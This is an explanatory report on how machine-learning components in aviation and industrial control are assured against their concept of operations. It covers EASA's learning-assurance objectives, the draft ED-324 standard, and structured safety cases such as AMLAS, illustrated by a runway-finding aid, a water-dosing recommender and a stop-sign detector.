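# Assuring machine-learning systems against their intended concept of operations in safety- and security-critical deployments

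## What it means to assure a learned component against its operating concept

A concept of operations (ConOps) describes how people will use a system: who they are, what tasks they will do with it, in what situations, how they and the machine will divide the work, and what the limits of use are. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a required property, such as safety. Aviation regulators, owners of power and water plants, and armed forces have long needed both, and now need them for systems that contain machine learning. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts the numerical parameters of a mathematical function (the model) until its outputs fit a large collection of examples.

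Assuring a learned component against its concept of operations (ConOps) means showing that it is good enough for the specific use the ConOps describes, which is different from showing that it is accurate. A model with an excellent average score may do badly in the one situation the operation depends on. A fairly weak model can be acceptable if a trained person checks each output and has time to do so.

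Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set it out in a non-binding concept paper in March 2024. The paper also applies the terms to a real prototype, a camera-based aid that finds the runway for a pilot.

### The runway aid and its nested domains

The company Daedalean built the aid for general aviation, which is broadly private and other non-airline flying. Its only external sensor is a camera on the aircraft's nose. A neural network finds hard-surface runways in the camera image, and the pilot selects one or lets the flight plan do so. During the final descent, the cockpit display shows how far the aircraft is from the intended glide path, sideways and vertically, much as a radio-based instrument landing system would. The guidance switches off when the software estimates that its own uncertainty is high, or when the image looks unlike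 the training examples. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks a model's inputs or outputs during use and triggers a safe response in this way.

A ConOps for the aid would name the pilot as its user and state what training the designers assume. It would describe the task of lining up with a chosen runway and descending to it, with scenarios that run from the first sighting of the runway, in cruise or in a holding pattern, to the decision to land or go around. EASA wants such scenarios to cover degraded operation too, so one should include losing the guidance late in the approach. The document would say little about the division of work, because the aid only displays information and the pilot makes every decision and flies the aircraft. It would limit the aid's use to daylight, weather good enough to fly by sight, and hard-surface runways.

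If the manufacturer then connected the same network to the autopilot, the ConOps would change even though the model's parameters would not. EASA notes that the safety assessment would then have to consider more severe failures. Evidence that was sufficient for a display might no longer be enough.

The ConOps includes the operational domain (OD), the conditions under which the whole system is meant to operate. For the runway aid, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. Each has a permitted range, and one range may depend on another. For example, the lateral deviation that the system must handle could shrink as the aircraft gets closer to the runway.

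The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD to the level of the learned component, and some of its parameters have no counterpart at the level of the whole aircraft. Here it adds the brightness and contrast of the image. "Daytime, good visibility" is enough for a pilot, but the network receives only 512 by 512 coloured pixels, and a low sun on a wet runway can produce unusual pixel values even on a clear day. The people who collect training pictures have to know how much glare to include, so EASA defines the ODD by the distribution of each parameter as well as its range. The ODD must therefore state how common glare is as well as how bad it may get. EASA adapted the definition from a standard for self-driving cars, whose engineers use "operational design domain" for the whole automated driving system, so the term can refer to different levels in different industries.

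The unit that an ODD applies to also needs a defined boundary. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are drafting a joint standard for machine learning. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of that draft, defines a machine-learning (ML) constituent as one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity for assurance. In the runway aid, the constituent would include the network, the code that crops and prepares each image, and the code that smooths the network's estimates from frame to frame. If the cropping code cuts off a corner of the runway, the network will give a bad answer even if it was trained well, and a test of the network alone would miss the problem. The boundary also separates the constituent from the camera and the display, which existing standards for conventional equipment continue to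 cover.

### Why tracing code to requirements stops working

Conventional assurance in aviation runs from the top down. Engineers break an aircraft's functions into systems and the systems into items of hardware and software, writing requirements at each step for the one below. At the bottom, every piece of source code must trace to a requirement. For example, one requirement might be that the display shall remove the guidance whenever the validity flag is false. A programmer turns this into a few lines of code, a reviewer reads them, and a tester sets the flag to false and watches the display. Anyone can trace the code back to the hazard that prompted the requirement, which is a pilot trusting misleading guidance. Tracing also exposes code that has no requirement, which somebody must then justify or delete.

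A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE examined whether machine learning fits this scheme. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed the existing standards for software, hardware and systems and set out what a new standard would need. In a later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE summarised three ways in which learned models differ from conventional software. Engineers develop a learned model from data instead of starting from knowledge that people have written down as requirements and models. People cannot directly understand a trained model's design, whereas conventional software is designed for them to read and audit. Unlike source code, the low-level design that the machine develops does not trace to functional requirements.

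A requirement for the runway aid could be to locate the four corners of the runway. Training then sets the network's parameters, but no single parameter or obvious group of them corresponds to "corner". A reviewer could read every parameter and still have little idea whether the network will work with snow along the runway's edge. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) attributes this to the fact that a statistical algorithm infers the intended behaviour from data, whereas a conventional developer would specify and program it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says more cautiously that passing requirements down from level to level may not fully describe learned behaviour.

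The traceability gap is confined to the inside of the ML constituent. The constituent as a whole can still have testable requirements. Daedalean's were conditions on how the size of the errors is distributed over a sequence of frames. The software that runs the network is ordinary code and can be traced in the usual way. But requirements can no longer be linked to the details that produce the network's behaviour, so testers lose a useful form of inference. When two inputs take the same path through conventional code, a tester has some reason to expect that if one passes, the other will too. Two runway pictures that look alike to a person give much weaker grounds for that expectation.

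EASA adds a new kind of assurance, learning assurance, for the learned part. The older kind, development assurance, consists of planned activities to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Learning assurance does the same, with sufficient confidence, for errors in a model's data, training and implementation. Its definition also covers a specified level of performance, the ability to cope with unseen data, and robustness, which the definition of development assurance does not.

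Data thus take over part of the job that detailed requirements used to do. The ConOps still describes what the system is for, but it now also determines which examples engineers collect. EASA calls a precise ConOps essential for this reason. If the ConOps doesn't mention that some of the airfields have snow in winter, nobody photographs snowy runways. A programmer may notice a gap in a specification and ask about it, but a learning algorithm produces a model regardless, and that model will return an answer for a snowy runway as it would for any other.

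### Data sets and frozen models

Developers divide their examples into three sets. They use the training data set to determine the model's parameters, and the validation data set to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers in the network. They hold back the test data set to measure how well the finished model performs. (The word "validation" causes confusion in mixed teams because systems engineers use it to mean checking that the requirements are the right ones.) Keeping the sets separate helps developers avoid overestimating the model's performance. A large network can partly memorise its training examples, and if a team tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score is partly due to luck.

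Splitting images at random doesn't adequately separate training data from test data. Two frames taken a fraction of a second apart during one landing are almost identical, and a random split could put one in each set. According to EASA, Daedalean took runways and landings into account when dividing its images, so that the test set would include runways absent from the training data. Independent groups prepared the sets, and nobody marked the runway corners in the test images until the test phase began.

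EASA defines generalisation, the ability to perform well on unseen data, for data from the same distribution as the training set. Even a good test score therefore applies to real flights only to the extent that the test pictures resemble those the camera will take in use, in kind and in frequency. The operational profile is the probability with which each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. A test set with 2% hazy pictures provides rather little evidence about performance in a valley that has haze every other morning.

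All of this evidence concerns one fixed set of parameters. In offline learning, developers freeze the model at the end of development, so the model they tested is the one that operates, apart from any conversion needed to run it on the target hardware. In online learning, the parameters keep changing with the data that come in during operation, so earlier test results describe a previous version of the model. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval, and SAE International and EUROCAE also exclude online learning from the first issue of their standard to limit risk.

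A frozen model can still perform worse over time because its surroundings change. This decline, called model drift, is easier to see in a plant that runs for decades than in a single landing.

### Chemical dosing at a water works

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that controls physical processes, such as those in power stations and waterworks. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, issued joint advice on bringing AI into OT. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), lists giving recommendations to plant operators among the established and potential uses of AI.

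A hypothetical example of that use is a model that recommends chemical doses at a waterworks. The plant adds coagulant to make fine particles clump and settle, and chlorine to kill microbes, and the right amounts depend on the state of the incoming water. The model reads the water's cloudiness, temperature, acidity and flow rate from sensors and proposes a dose. An operator accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, and a conventional controller runs the pumps.

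The ConOps would name the control-room operators on each shift and the process engineer who reviews their decisions. It would have to cover an ordinary dry week, a storm that muddies the river within an hour, a fouled sensor, and a night when the model is down and one person is on duty. It would divide the work so that the model never commands a pump. Its limits would include the permitted water sources, the flow range, the highest and lowest doses the model may propose, and the maximum age of a usable sensor reading. The OD would describe conditions at the works, such as season, source and flow. The ODD would describe the model's inputs: the ranges and combinations of readings, how often they arrive, and how many may be missing.

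This operator is less able to catch an error than the pilot. The pilot's display shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked on it, so a glance is enough to check their position. A wrong dose looks like any other number, and its effect may appear only later, in a measurement further along the works. Human approval of every output is therefore a weaker safeguard for the operator than for the pilot, who approves by choosing to follow the guidance. CISA also warns that operators who over-rely on AI may miss critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Drift has more possible causes here too. A new coagulant or a second river intake alters the process from which the model learned, and such changes can affect a model's performance, according to the same CISA guidance.

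The water works also helps distinguish safety from security, which people often confuse. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of physical harm to people, property or the environment. Security is the protection of information and systems against deliberate interference with their confidentiality, integrity or availability. CISA's guidance makes much the same distinction, using "safety" only for physical, or functional, safety and "security" for the properties of information and information systems. Its examples of operational technology that can do harm include systems that deliver chemical agents.

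A chlorine overdose caused by a worn sensor is a safety problem but not a security problem. If an intruder altered the sensor's readings and the model recommended a dose based on them, the overdose is both, because a breach of integrity led to the harm. An intruder might instead only copy years of plant data. This causes no immediate injury, but CISA notes that attackers can use such data to target the physical process more precisely in a later attack.

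### Unsettled rules and rival views

Aviation has not yet turned this vocabulary into a finished set of rules. EASA published a first proposal for AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also opened for comment a new issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to more techniques and to operations with no person present. The SAE and EUROCAE draft drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, and its first issue leaves out information security and human factors. EUROCAE lists a separate draft report on information security, targeted for the end of 2026. In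 the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Engineers and regulators disagree about where confidence in a learned component should mainly come from. Some rely on controlled development, a disciplined path from the ConOps through the data to the trained model, with checks at each step. Others want an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use; a safety case is an assurance case about safety. Advocates of limited trust expect the model to be wrong sometimes, so they focus on runtime monitors, conventional back-ups and restrictions on what the model can affect. Those who favour realistic testing would rather watch the whole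 system at work, with its real users and in conditions close to the real operation, than infer its fitness from how it was built. Few people hold only one of these views, and most of the disagreement is about which kind of evidence should count most. People in all four groups also disagree about whether specialists should assure safety and security separately or practise co-assurance, which means coordinating the two in linked cases or a single one.

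## The case for controlling how the model is specified and trained

EASA and the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee base their confidence in a model mainly on how it was developed. They argue first that a test result means little without a record of what lies behind it. Suppose a supplier offers a runway-finding network that scored 99% on 50,000 pictures, but can say nothing more about it. An aircraft maker would need to know whether the network had trained on the same runways, who labelled the pictures, and whether they resemble the approaches its customers will fly. The model's parameters do not contain this information, which is hard to recover later if nobody recorded it during development.

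Testers of conventional software can find some of the gaps in their tests by measuring structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, and examining the code that wasn't run. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies, explain that this fails for neural networks because every neuron is active to some degree on every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Somebody therefore has to work out in advance what the tests should contain, and EASA starts that work at the ConOps.

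EASA sets out the route as numbered objectives for anyone applying for approval, and arranges the later ones in a W-shaped process. Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V. The left arm goes down from the requirements for the whole system to the design of its parts, and the right arm goes up through tests of each part to a test of the whole. In a joint project from July 2019 to March 2020, EASA and Daedalean added a second V inside the first for the learned part, making a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a follow-up project by the same partners, describes the steps. The first project used a landing aid as its example, and the second used a camera system that spots other aircraft.

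### From users to functions

Under the first objective, CO-01, the applicant lists the people who will use the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected skills. For the runway aid, "pilot" is not specific enough, because someone who flies ten hours a year and an instructor who flies every day may differ in how quickly they notice wrong guidance. CO-02 adds each user's goals and main tasks, which EASA wants described at the highest level at which the person and the machine interact. The applicant would therefore list "line up with the runway and descend to it" but not "find the corners of the runway", which the machine does internally.

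The applicant then defines what counts as the system (CO-03), which varies by sector. On an aircraft, a system is a combination of items arranged to perform a function, so the pilot is outside it. Under European law, an air traffic management system includes procedures and people as well as equipment. If a control tower used a similar network to watch its runways, the safety assessment would therefore also have to cover the controllers and their procedures.

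EASA's objective CO-04 covers the ConOps itself. EASA defines a scenario as a sequence of actions, in a given context, that responds to a triggering event and aims at completing a task. One scenario for the runway aid might begin when the guidance disappears two kilometres from the runway, in haze, with a second runway parallel to the first. The pilot notices the blank display, looks outside, and either continues by eye or goes around. From the written scenario, designers learn that the display must make a loss of guidance obvious, the people collecting pictures learn that they need parallel runways, and testers learn that they must try approaches in which the aid fails halfway.

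Engineers use the same scenarios in the hazard assessment to work out what happens if a function stops or gives a wrong output. In good weather, losing guidance is mostly a nuisance, but guidance that steadily points to the left of the runway is worse because the pilot may follow it. EASA also wants user representatives to take part from planning through approval, and the applicant to document how it used their input (CO-05).

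CO-06 is a functional breakdown. The applicant splits the system into functions, and those into smaller ones, until each belongs to a particular piece of hardware or software. For the runway aid the list might run:

- capture an image and crop it
- find the runway's corners
- smooth the estimates over successive frames
- compute the deviation from the glide path
- decide whether the result is good enough to show, and draw it

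In this version, only finding the corners needs a learned model. Ordinary code can turn the corners into a deviation using geometry, and an ordinary reviewer can check it. Every function that stays conventional keeps its line-by-line traceability, which is one of the better practical arguments for breaking the task into functions before training starts.

### From the operational domain to the data

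The applicant next refines the OD into an ODD for the ML constituent. Under objective DA-03, each ODD parameter should trace to an OD parameter where one exists. For example, distance to the runway appears in both, and the two ranges should agree.

EASA lists six OD parameters for the runway aid. If a team divides each into only four bands, it has 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations to consider, and adding image brightness and contrast brings the total to 65,536. Many of these never occur. For example, an aircraft 200 metres from the runway is not at 3,000 feet on any normal approach. Linking the parameters' ranges lets the team exclude such cases and spend its flying hours on the rest.

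The rest becomes a set of requirements on the data, covering how many pictures are needed, from how many runways, in what conditions, and how precisely they must be labelled. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe two objectives, DM-07 and DM-08, under which the applicant verifies the data against requirements of this kind, including completeness, accuracy and correct labelling. If the people marking the corners consistently place them a few pixels too far out, the network will learn the same offset. Test pictures with the same fault would hide the mistake, because the network's output would match the faulty labels.

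EASA tells applicants what to produce at these stages but leaves the method to them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a five-step method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Each step has a defined output that the next step takes as its input. The first three produce the operational scenarios, a table that specifies the OD, and an allocation of functions that identifies the learned parts. The developer then derives the ODD from these outputs, with the range and distribution of each parameter, and uses it to help choose the model's inputs.

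The DLR team adapted ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard on requirements, for the ConOps. The developer describes the current system, justifies the change, describes the new system, allocates the tasks and writes the scenarios, including some in which the system is outside its intended conditions. This work is a modest but useful addition to EASA's definitions. EASA had said which properties an OD and an ODD should have. The DLR team gave both a tabular language and a procedure for filling in the tables, so a reviewer has a better chance of following a parameter from one to the other.

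The team tried the framework on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress data. ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft, relies on precalculated data that current certified avionics can barely store. Neural networks can replace this data and use much less memory, but they reproduce it imperfectly. Other researchers have therefore proposed Safety Net, a hybrid design that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct.

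For PYCASX, the framework produced a more detailed ODD than others researchers had defined for the same use. This result concerns the specification and does not show that a network developed from the more detailed ODD gives pilots better advice. Collision avoidance is also a fairly easy case for the method because the precalculated data supply the right answer for every input they cover, whereas someone specifying the runway aid must first decide what glare is and how to measure it. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their steps meet only some of EASA's objectives and cannot support a complete assurance case.

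### Training and evaluating the model

Both Daedalean projects concern supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer. Cima and colleagues define this as approximating a function *f*, too complex to program directly, from pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*) + *δ*). In the runway aid, *x* would be a picture, *f*(*x*) the true position of the corners, and *δ* the small error people make when marking them. Training produces a model that imitates *f* on the examples, but how well it does so on other inputs is an open question.

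Before training starts, the team decides how it will measure performance, which kinds of model it will try, how it will choose between them, and what software and hardware it will use. If it chose the measure afterwards, it could pick one that flatters the model. For example, a network could have an average corner error of only three pixels and still mistake a taxiway for the runway in one approach out of a hundred. Once these decisions are made, the team repeats training and validation until one model is left, and only then uses the test data.

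Objective LM-04 calls for a quantified bound on generalisation, a limit on how far performance on new data may fall below measured performance. The simplest such bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a team tests one finished model on *n* independent pictures and counts each answer as right or wrong, then with probability at least 1 − *α* the measured error rate lies within √(ln(2/*α*) / (2*n*)) of the true rate. With 10,000 pictures and *α* = 1%, the margin is about 1.6 percentage points. If the team instead compares fifty models on those pictures and keeps the best, the margin must hold for all fifty at once and grows to about 2.1 points. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that evaluating several models on the test set needs careful control.

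The assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice. Frames from one landing are so alike that 10,000 frames from twenty landings provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent pictures. The bound's reliability is also limited by the quality of the ODD and the data collected from it. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, and they describe the methods for LM-04 as still under investigation in MLEAP, a research project that EASA managed. EASA says in its September 2026 conference paper that the project's topics, which also include data completeness and robustness, are central to making AI assurance practicable.

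The evaluation should also record where the model fails, because the safety assessment depends on this information. If the runway aid's errors cluster on runways with snow along the edges, the team can collect more snowy pictures and retrain, exclude snow from the ODD, or have the runtime monitor remove the guidance when it detects snow. Excluding snow changes the limits of use, so the team would have to amend the ConOps, and the pilots would have to know about the change. Real projects will return to earlier steps like this, although the W shows a single pass from left to right.

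### Moving the model into the aircraft

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then run it on much smaller ones in the aircraft. To make it fit, they may round its parameters to fewer digits or remove parts that contribute little. Any such change can alter the answers slightly, which may matter most for pictures that the network only just got right. Objective LM-06, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, requires the applicant to document these changes and demonstrate that they do not degrade the model's behaviour.

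The team then verifies the converted model on the platform that will fly, measuring accuracy again along with conventional properties such as memory use and execution time. Execution time matters because an aircraft approaching at 70 knots covers about 70 metres in two seconds, so even a perfect position estimate is out of date if it arrives two seconds late. Cima and colleagues treat it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when the model moves from the development computers to the operational ones. Much of their second project was about this, since the first had considered performance apart from any particular hardware.

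The inner part of the W ends with a separate check, which Cima and colleagues call independent data and learning verification. It is meant to confirm that the developers used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements. For the runway aid, the checkers might count the hazy pictures specified in the data requirements and look for test runways in the training set. Finally, the team returns to established system methods to verify the complete aid, with its camera, display and conventional code, against the original requirements.

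The records remain useful after approval. If the manufacturer later changes the processor, it has to analyse which objectives the change affects, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. The analysis is feasible only if somebody knows exactly which data, settings and conversion steps produced the model in service. The same records help investigators after an incident. An engineer who finds that the aid missed a runway with faded markings can check whether the training set contained such runways.

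### How much of this a system needs

EASA scales the work by two measures, one of which is the AI level, meaning how much the machine decides and does in relation to its user. The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2.

| AI level | What the system does | Authority left to the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Sorting or predicting information for display |
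| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the user's direction | Full | Automatic landing that the pilot can override |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and adjusts the division of tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user steps in on an alert | Limited | One operator supervising a fleet of drones |
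| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Operation with nobody overseeing it |

The runway aid is in Level 1 if it only displays guidance. If an autopilot followed that guidance and the pilot could override every action, the aid would move to Level 2A. The level applies to the whole system and is based on the most it can do, so an aid that could fly the approach would count as 2A even for pilots who never engaged that function. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

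The other measure is criticality. Aviation engineers assign each item of hardware or software a development assurance level based on how severe the consequences of its failure could be. Level A generally corresponds to catastrophic failures, B to hazardous ones, C to major and D to minor. Higher levels require meeting more objectives and providing stricter evidence. EASA always expects the full initial analysis, including the ConOps and the safety assessment, but adjusts the depth of the later work according to both measures.

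EASA also says it will initially refuse ML constituents that contain Level A or B items, because operating experience is limited and it does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives. For unsupervised learning, in which the examples come without correct answers, it will accept only Level D. In conventional systems, designers can sometimes justify a lower level for an item because the rest of the system protects against its failure. EASA does not allow this for items inside an ML constituent.

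### The draft industry standard and the pending rules

The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard, ED-324/ARP6983, would give manufacturers an agreed way of doing much of this. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. The standard centres on the ML constituent, which can be either a container for several items of hardware and software or part of a single item. In both cases, the constituent's boundary marks where conventional system development ends and the new learning process begins.

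Besides leaving out online learning, the first issue of the standard covers only supervised models, up to Level C. A manufacturer must do the hazard assessment first, and if the result is above Level C, it cannot use the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE present the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit matches EASA's for aircraft, but for air traffic software the draft extends to the second-highest software assurance level, which EASA's 2024 paper excludes. An air traffic supplier could therefore follow the standard fully and still have a system that EASA would not accept under that paper.

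Publication of ED-324 has slipped more than once. EUROCAE once aimed for the end of 2025, and in August 2025 the committee was targeting June 2026. In early December 2026 it is still a draft, and EUROCAE now gives 31 December as the publication date. The working group next meets on 7 December, which leaves little time for another round of changes. Supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) are due in mid-2027.

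EASA's own rules are at a similar stage. EASA wrote its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's public list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, did not include it at the end of May 2026, and EASA's summary of its recent work that September mentioned only the first.

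The new issue of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, extends the guidance to Level 3 and covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. The comment period closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed the paper as a proposal. It is the last concept paper in EASA's current plan. In the meantime, EASA handles applications one at a time, through special conditions and similar project documents based on the concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it has already done so for several manufacturers. The process view therefore has a detailed method, but no finished European standard or rule yet.

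### Good processes and bad products

Records of careful development are direct evidence about the developers' work but only indirect evidence about the model. A team could consult its pilots, trace every parameter and have two people label each image, and still end up with a network that fails on a wet runway under a low sun.

Supporters reply that their process includes examining the product, since learning assurance covers the model's performance as well as its development. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen model that will fly. The SAE and EUROCAE committee states that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". In its view, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

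This refutes the charge that the process is only paperwork, but it makes assurance depend heavily on the threshold and the test data. Those data are unlikely to reveal a failure in a combination of conditions that nobody thought to put in the ODD. The committee answers that requirements for performance and data quality come from the system level, where the hazard assessment has already established what an error could do. That helps in choosing the threshold, but does much less to address a condition that everybody overlooked.

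Aviation practice offers some support for the process view. Authorities approve conventional software without quantifying its reliability, because they accept that recognised development methods have reduced the risk of a dangerous error far enough. The precedent is limited because those methods include tracing code to requirements and measuring structural coverage, and neither check works for neural networks. In addition to relying on this precedent, EASA has applicants identify the sources of uncertainty in a model and mitigate their effects in the safety assessment.

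The more convincing reply is that EASA does not rely on the development process alone. It accepts that applicants may not always understand a model's workings well enough to satisfy every objective, and its framework includes a separate block of measures for the remaining risk. It also requires continued analysis of operating data and incidents once the system is in service. Its exclusion of functions whose failure could be catastrophic reflects the same reasoning, but also partly supports the critics, because there would be less reason for that limit if controlling development were enough by itself.

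Experience so far comes from less demanding functions. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. Collins Aerospace brought it a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company deliberately chose a Level D function, with a pilot considering each suggestion. Its submission covered much the same topics as EASA's route: the network's design and ODD, the data and how the company had collected them, the training procedure, and test results against the requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded the agreement in an approved document that applies to several equipment standards.

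That account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins. It is good evidence that a regulator can work with this kind of material, and that the European and American approaches end up requiring similar things. It provides little evidence on whether models developed this way fail less often than others. Establishing that would take service records or a direct comparison. In 2024, EASA wrote that current machine learning might not yet be able to meet some of the objectives the agency had just set.

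## The case for a structured argument backed by evidence

An applicant who has met every objective in EASA's process has extensive records of the scenarios, the ODD, the counts of hazy pictures and the test results. Somebody still has to explain why those records together mean that this aid is safe enough for these pilots at these airfields. Advocates of assurance cases want the developer to write that explanation for each deployment, so that other people can challenge it before anyone relies on it.

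Advocates prefer a structured argument mainly because safety depends on much outside the model. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give the example of software that looks for cancer in X-ray images. How good it has to be depends partly on how closely an independent clinician checks its output. Another example, a model that predicts deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care, is highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with how full the unit is. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one hospital and dangerous in another. A checklist for all hospitals would have to omit such differences or try to list them all.

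A good checklist must also be based on experience. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the London consultancy Adelard, point out that standards for autonomous and learning systems are few and mostly unproven in practice. A manufacturer could comply with all of them and still be unable to argue that they cover everything that matters. More standards have appeared since, but the gap remains, as the state of EASA's rules shows.

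### Claims, context, argument and evidence

An assurance case starts from a claim, which is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Suppose the owners of the water works want to claim that their dosing model is acceptably safe. The context fixes what they mean: this works, its permitted water sources, and an operator who approves each dose. The claim is too broad to test directly, so the authors of the case break it into narrower ones:

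- the model proposes a harmful dose less often than some stated rate
- operators notice harmful proposals and reject them in time
- the conventional controller refuses any dose above a fixed maximum

The evidence at the bottom might consist of test results for the model, a trial with the real shift operators, and an ordinary software test of the controller. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels. Adelard attaches a "side claim" to each step to justify it. Here the side claim would have to be that the three narrower claims cover every way a bad dose could reach the water. An engineer might object that the controller only stops doses that are too high, and that too little chlorine leaves microbes alive. Someone reading only the test reports could easily miss that gap.

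The written context also helps when the operation changes. If the owners cut the night shift to one person, the operator trial may no longer support the second claim. They can use the argument's structure to find which evidence to renew.

Authors usually draw the structured argument as a diagram. In the widely used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims appear as goals, each linked to its context and assumptions, and the branches end in evidence. Adelard uses a similar scheme called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Regulators of nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control have required safety cases for some time, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists several road-vehicle standards among those that now promote them.

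### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the case while the model is being developed. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a pattern, a ready-made piece of argument with blanks for the component's details. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the method for a camera-based stop-sign detector in a self-driving car.

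| Stage | What it takes from the operating context | What it produces, besides its part of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The environment, the design of the whole system, and the system's safety requirements | Safety requirements for the component, whatever technology it uses |
| 2. Requirements | The conditions that vary in use, and how far | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, and results of checking them |
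| 3. Data | The same conditions, plus the equipment and objects involved | Data requirements, three data sets, and results of checking them |
| 4. Learning | The limits of the target hardware and the consequences of each kind of error | A model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Realistic situations that are likely to cause trouble | Independent results, and a justification of the data behind them |
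| 6. Deployment | The actual hardware, the connected systems and the expected inputs | A log of assumptions and the results of integration tests |

In the scoping stage, engineers ask how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles they can tolerate, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They combine the answer with the number of signs the car will encounter, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames.

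At 30 frames a second, that 1% would allow a false stop sign roughly every three seconds. The requirement makes sense only because the car's decision software can compare many frames before it acts. The same detector would be dangerous in a car that braked the first time it detected a stop sign.

The requirements stage turns these figures into something developers can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many of the signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. The detector must score at least 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and with signs that are damaged or up to half hidden. Domain experts then review the targets, or the team simulates a car that just meets them to see what happens.

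The York method has four criteria for the data. Relevance means that the pictures resemble what this car's camera will see. Accuracy refers to the labels, balance refers to the number of examples of each sign, and completeness refers to how well the data cover the conditions from the previous stage. The team then trains many candidate models, which in the example start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. Several may pass, and to choose between them the developers have to weigh missed signs against false detections, which requires knowing how each mistake would affect the car.

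People who did not develop the model verify it, using pictures that are deliberately harder than average, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Mathematical proof can sometimes add to the tests by showing that small changes to an image won't change the model's answer, but Paterson and colleagues note that current techniques don't scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

Before deployment, the team logs its assumptions about hardware, software and inputs, and repeats the tests on the car's own computer. It also plans how to detect when an assumption fails in service. In a hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer, problems during deployment led the team to revisit its hazard analysis. One was that the system could classify a sample correctly and still mark too little of the tissue on the map it gave the clinician, a hazard nobody had identified during design.

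Much of this resembles learning assurance, and a team could use many of the same records for both. The York method also requires the team to state why each record supports the safety claim. Experience so far suggests that this matters most in the early stages. When researchers applied AMLAS to the "AI Clinician", which recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, they had the most difficulty with scoping and requirements. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers first had to agree on what an unsafe treatment was.

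The method covers only the learned component, and mainly when that component is a frozen model trained with supervised learning. The team still needs a wider case for the whole vehicle or hospital system.
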